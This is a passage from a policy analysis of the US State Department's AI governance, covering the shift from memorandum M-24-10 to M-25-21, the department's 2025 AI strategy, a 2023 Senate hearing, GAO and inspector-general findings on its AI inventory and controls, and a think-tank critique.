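President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, fifty days after the deadline for the safeguards. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directs his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025).

M-24-10 remained in place until 3 April, when the budget office replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, the office's new director, Vought (2025), told agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster, but he kept much of the old structure, including the chief AI officer, the governance board, the inventory, the public strategy and the duty to stop using AI that breaks the rules. He cited two authorities that were still in force, the Advancing American AI Act for the inventory and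 Executive Order 13960 for the principles.

The safeguards changed more:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category of risky AI | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Who can decide that a use on the list of presumed risks is not risky | Only the chief AI officer | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
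| Small pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them |
| Discrimination | Measure and reduce disparities between groups | Consider unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Notice of an adverse AI decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |

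For the passport applicant, losing the notice could matter most. She might still be able to appeal, but M-25-21 does not require the department to tell her that a model contributed to the refusal. Without knowing that, she might send in more documents when the problem was a bad score.

Some of the changes are defensible, though their benefits did not depend on dropping the notice. One category is simpler than two, and an office testing a tool on a few dozen files doesn't need the full process. Agencies also got another year to comply, which would have helped a department still writing its guidance.

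The department's plan to let StateChat help choose members of its promotion panels shows how much the safeguards still depend on the definition of high-impact AI. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for decisions about federal promotions. StateChat would help choose the people who make those decisions, so the department could argue that the safeguards do not apply, even though the choice of panelists may well affect who gets promoted.

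### The 2025 strategy

The department's 2025 strategy is more clearly linked to a White House requirement than its 2023 strategy was. M-25-21 gave agencies 180 days to publish a new AI strategy, and the department released its Enterprise Data and AI Strategy on 30 September 2025, which was both the deadline and the last day of the 2023 strategy's term.

The new strategy combines the department's data and AI plans and covers three years instead of two. HSToday's *State Department Releases 2026 AI Plan to Advance American First Foreign Policy* describes it as a roadmap for using data and AI to support an "America First" foreign policy. According to MeriTalk, its two goals are "cutting-edge statecraft for 21st century challenges" and "technological adoption through strategic enablement". Neither goal's name includes responsible use, which was one of four goals and part of the subtitle in the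 2023 strategy.

Much of the practical work continues, including StateChat, the AI.State website and wider access to data. The biggest addition is AI agents, which the department plans to use for administrative tasks, emergency responses and oversight of foreign assistance, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The site also quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that "winning the AI race is nonnegotiable", whereas the 2023 vision statement described using "trustworthy" AI "responsibly and securely". An October 2026 instruction changed the official vocabulary again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

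The contrast is less sharp on safeguards. The new strategy aims to streamline risk management so that staff can experiment securely. BABL AI reports that the department still emphasizes responsible and ethical use, and mentions a new AI Investment Management Group that helps coordinate the work. Streamlining its own process does not exempt the department from federal minimum requirements. For example, if an agent's findings became the main reason for cutting off a foreign aid recipient, M-25-21 would probably require testing, human oversight and a chance to appeal.

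The department's own rulebook, 20 FAM, also outlasted the 2023 strategy. *Government Use of AI Program*, a training outline from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, lists both 20 FAM and M-25-21 among the rules for the department's AI tools that lawyers should know when preparing visa cases.

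## How outside observers judged the strategy

Few outsiders seem to have evaluated the 2023 strategy itself. Journalists mostly described it when it came out, and senators questioned its leader within a week of its release, before there were results to discuss. Auditors and reporters were more critical later, when they looked at how the department tracked and supervised its AI.

### Press coverage

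The trade press emphasized different parts of the strategy but didn't assess any of them. MeriTalk listed the four goals and quoted the department's promise to guard against privacy breaches and biased results. ExecutiveGov's *State Department Releases Inaugural Enterprise AI Strategy* focused on infrastructure and faster purchasing, probably the parts that matter most to companies selling to the government. Federal News Network's headline, *State Dept prioritizes 'AI-ready workforce' in its first AI strategy*, emphasized staff.

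The Foreign Service Journal, published by the diplomats' professional association, covered the strategy in *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024), alongside rivalry with China, Executive Order 14110, and an agreement on military AI that 45 countries had joined. The article also notes that the department had begun work on AI standards before the executive order. But it quotes only officials and well-known outsiders, such as Google's chief executive, and no diplomat who would have to use the new tools.

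None of these articles discussed whether the goals were realistic or how to tell if the department had met them. They are good evidence of what the department announced, but they contain very little about the strategy's quality.

### What senators asked

The Senate hearing of 15 November 2023 lasted about 80 minutes, and most of the questions went to Nathaniel Fick, on matters such as China, European regulation and digital trade. No senator asked about the strategy by name. Graviss answered six questions about AI inside the department or related work, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record gives in full:

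| Senator | Question | Graviss's answer |
|---|---|---|
| James Risch | What would the "AI police" look like? | The department can set its own policy quickly, and its Responsible AI Official has a team that tests AI independently |
| Jeanne Shaheen | How will the department keep bias out of its AI? | Train staff, use good data and put requirements in software contracts |
| Jeanne Shaheen | Will AI speed up passports and visas? | The passport office does not use AI at present; elsewhere the department starts with small pilots |
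| Jeanne Shaheen | What does the department need to expand the pilots that succeed? | Resources for both infrastructure and staff |
| John Barrasso | Anything to add on TikTok and data? | Staff need reminding not to put sensitive information online, and the department should run AI on systems it controls |
| Chris Van Hollen | How strong is the American presence on international standards bodies? | One bureau's chief data officer uses analytics to help Americans win seats on such bodies |

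Graviss's answer on bias was the weakest. Training, data and contracts can all help, but he did not mention comparing a tool's error rates between groups of people, which is the most direct way to test for bias. Four months later, the White House budget office required that comparison for rights-impacting AI.

In his opening statement, Risch, the committee's senior Republican, supported using data in diplomacy, partly because it could counteract groupthink. But he said it "cannot just be a talking point" and that the department would have to change course when the data showed that a policy was not working. Graviss described better-informed negotiators and faster work by officials, but gave no example of a policy that the department had dropped or changed because of its data.

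Senator Ben Cardin, the chairman, sent follow-up questions in writing, two of them about the strategy. He asked what its vision was, and Graviss restated the vision statement and the four goals. Cardin also asked how the strategy changed the department's existing AI guidelines. Graviss said, among other things, that it would start department-wide "AI maturity processes" in line with Executive Order 14110. That answer is hard to reconcile with the strategy's objectives, which include no assessment of AI maturity.

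Cardin also asked what oversight would keep the tools safe. Graviss pointed to the AI Steering Committee and its chair, the Responsible AI Official. That official also led the testers Graviss had described to Risch as independent. Since the official reported to Graviss, the testers may have been independent of a tool's developers, but not of the office promoting AI.

According to other written answers, the department had hired nearly 60 data scientists and fellows from the U.S. Digital Corps, a federal program for early-career technologists. Graviss said competition with private employers was the main obstacle to hiring more, and he hoped special incentive pay would help.

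Graviss also said that data scientists had cut the time to produce climate briefings on 190 countries from nine hours to nine seconds. Cardin had asked for examples of AI and machine learning, but this may have been ordinary automation, because Graviss separately mentioned that the same team was exploring AI.

Cardin asked whether the department would label and authenticate the content on its public website so that readers could tell it from AI-generated fakes. Graviss made no firm commitment on this question. He said the department would develop a plan consistent with guidance issued under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked.

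### GAO's review of the inventory

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a more thorough review a month after the strategy came out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported a total of 1,241 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022. The State Department reported 71 of them, and its inventory was one of 15 in which GAO found gaps or errors.

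GAO found three problems with the department's AI inventory. Some entries had missing or incorrect information. The inventory also included research and development projects, which agencies were supposed to leave out. Finally, the department later decided that 15 entries were not AI, a problem GAO found at only one other agency, the Department of Homeland Security. If those 15 were among the 71 entries, about a fifth of the inventory was not AI.

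State officials said they listed research projects because they expected them to go into regular use. This defense is reasonable, since agencies had to include planned uses but exclude research, and a project moving from research to use could fit either description. It doesn't explain the 15 entries that were not AI, or the missing information. Agencies were supposed to give details such as the responsible office, a contact person and whether a tool was already in use. Without them, a supervisor may not know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

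GAO's one recommendation to the department was to complete the required information and follow the instructions for the inventory. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. In August 2024, it told GAO that it planned to update the inventory under the budget office's new guidance but gave no completion date.

GAO's recommendation was still open in April 2026, but the faults may have been fixed by then, because GAO had posted no update since August 2024 and the department had published a newer inventory after that. The department checks each entry with its owner and holds information sessions and office hours to help staff report their uses of AI (State Department, 2024). These steps address the kind of errors GAO found, though nobody outside the department seems to have tested whether they work.

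In the same review, GAO gave 12 agencies recommendations about other federal AI requirements, such as planning to bring existing tools into line with Executive Order 13960 or retire them. The State Department received none of these recommendations, so it was apparently among the ten agencies that had met every such requirement.

GAO's findings all concern an inventory that the department compiled before it had an AI strategy. They are better read as a description of the problem Goal 3 had to solve than as an evaluation of the strategy.

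### Nine deleted entries

According to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*, the department removed nine entries from the inventory a few months later, about a week after the White House budget office released draft guidance for the 2024 inventories. Under the draft, agencies had to keep retired uses listed and mark them as no longer in use.

The number overstates how much disappeared. Two of the nine were second listings of tools that stayed on the list under another office. Two more were both listings of a single pilot, which analyzed behavior in online surveys to gauge public sentiment abroad. That leaves six uses that vanished completely:

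- the survey pilot
- a forecasting pilot, applied to COVID cases and to violent events in relation to tweets
- a system for testing Facebook advertisements
- a tool for dividing foreign audiences into segments
- a tool for measuring the department's public outreach
- a pilot that used verified images to confirm the delivery of aid in conflict areas that officials could not visit

The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about the deletions, and the budget office declined to comment. The deletions may have an innocent explanation. GAO had recently told the department to clean up its inventory, and some of the deleted entries may not have been AI. The Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security had also changed their lists outside the annual schedule. The guidance was only a draft, so the department did not have to follow it yet.

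The forecasting pilot is harder to explain this way. The department had told FedScoop a year earlier that it had shut the pilot down, and under the draft, agencies were supposed to keep entries of that kind. Four of the six missing uses involved media, advertising or public opinion, where outsiders have an obvious interest in knowing what the government has tried. A short note beside each deletion would have let them see whether the department was correcting a mistake or had abandoned the project.

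### Looking for the audits

The strategy says that the department will require regular safety assessments and internal audits of its AI. Dillon Bergin quoted that promise in *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*, a request made through MuckRock, a website for filing and publishing public-records requests. Bergin asked for every assessment and audit of the declassification model and of the AI tools that the department was testing for handling FOIA requests.

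The department received the request on 8 January 2025 and put it in its track for complex cases. It said it could not meet the legal deadline of 20 working days because it had to search other offices. It later sent Bergin a letter and marked the request "Closed". It is unclear whether he got any records, so the outcome doesn't show whether the audits exist.

The department's independent inspector general has published one audit that tests the AI rules in practice, though largely incidentally. State Department OIG's *Audit of Selected Bureau of Population, Refugees, and Migration Awards* (2025) examines three grants for helping migrants settle in Latin American countries. One grant, worth nearly $2.5 million, went to the AVSI Foundation, a nonprofit that helped Venezuelans in Brazil find work.

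AVSI had agreed to report on 16 performance indicators, but its final report left out the results for two. The official overseeing the grant did not notice, and asked StateChat to summarize AVSI's achievement on each indicator. The official then put the answer into the bureau's monitoring report, labeled as AI-generated. The summary also lacked those results, and the bureau never fully determined whether the project had met its objectives.

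StateChat's mistake was an omission, not a fabrication, and a hurried official summarizing the report by hand could have made it too. Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on human review as the main safeguard. A reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing an AI summary with its source, but to catch this omission the official would have had to compare the summary with the original list of indicators. A fluent summary may make that extra step seem unnecessary.

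The auditors also found that by July 2025, less than three months before the strategy ended, the refugee bureau had not set up the AI controls that 20 FAM 201 required. Each bureau using AI had to document who was responsible for it, keep an inventory of its uses, and certify that each use met the department's principles for trustworthy AI.

The bureau replied that it followed the department's guidance on AI, but it accepted the recommendation to create its own oversight process for using AI to review grant reports. The State Department OIG has since closed the recommendation as implemented. The audit of one bureau doesn't establish how common the problem was. But the auditors were checking grants and found the missing controls only because someone had labeled the summary, so other bureaus probably lacked them too.

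There is little sign of a broader audit. State Department OIG (2024) lists a report on the intelligence bureau's "Implementation of Emerging Technology", which could well cover AI, but the report is classified. State Department OIG's *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2025) includes audits of password management, mobile devices and travel cards, but no audit of the department's AI. The inspector general's office had other pressures, as the department had just taken over many foreign aid programs and a lapse in government funding had delayed the office's work.

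### Was the department too cautious?

In April 2025, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Castro's critique of the department's AI plans. *Unlocking the Promise of AI for the State Department* argued that the department should aim higher and take more risks. The paper discussed a leaked draft executive order on reorganizing the department, which included instructions for adopting AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called the draft a hoax. The paper did not mention the 2023 strategy.

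Castro liked the draft's attention to security and its focus on labor-intensive work such as drafting documents. But he thought it was too cautious about risk. It had no long-term goal and didn't mention pilots, sandboxes, training or ways to learn from users. It also called for tools at the level of GPT-4o, a fixed standard that would soon be out of date.

Most of what Castro found missing from the draft order was already in the 2023 strategy. In Goal 2, the department promised training and incentives for staff, and in Goal 4 it described sandboxes and a path from small experiments to wider use. His criticism therefore applies more to the draft order than to the department's actual plans, and it supports the earlier strategy on several points.

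He went further than the strategy in two ways. He wanted every Foreign Service officer to complete an AI literacy course within six months, while the strategy only offered incentives for training. He also wanted performance metrics to guide which pilots the department expanded worldwide, which would have filled a gap because the strategy had no numerical targets.
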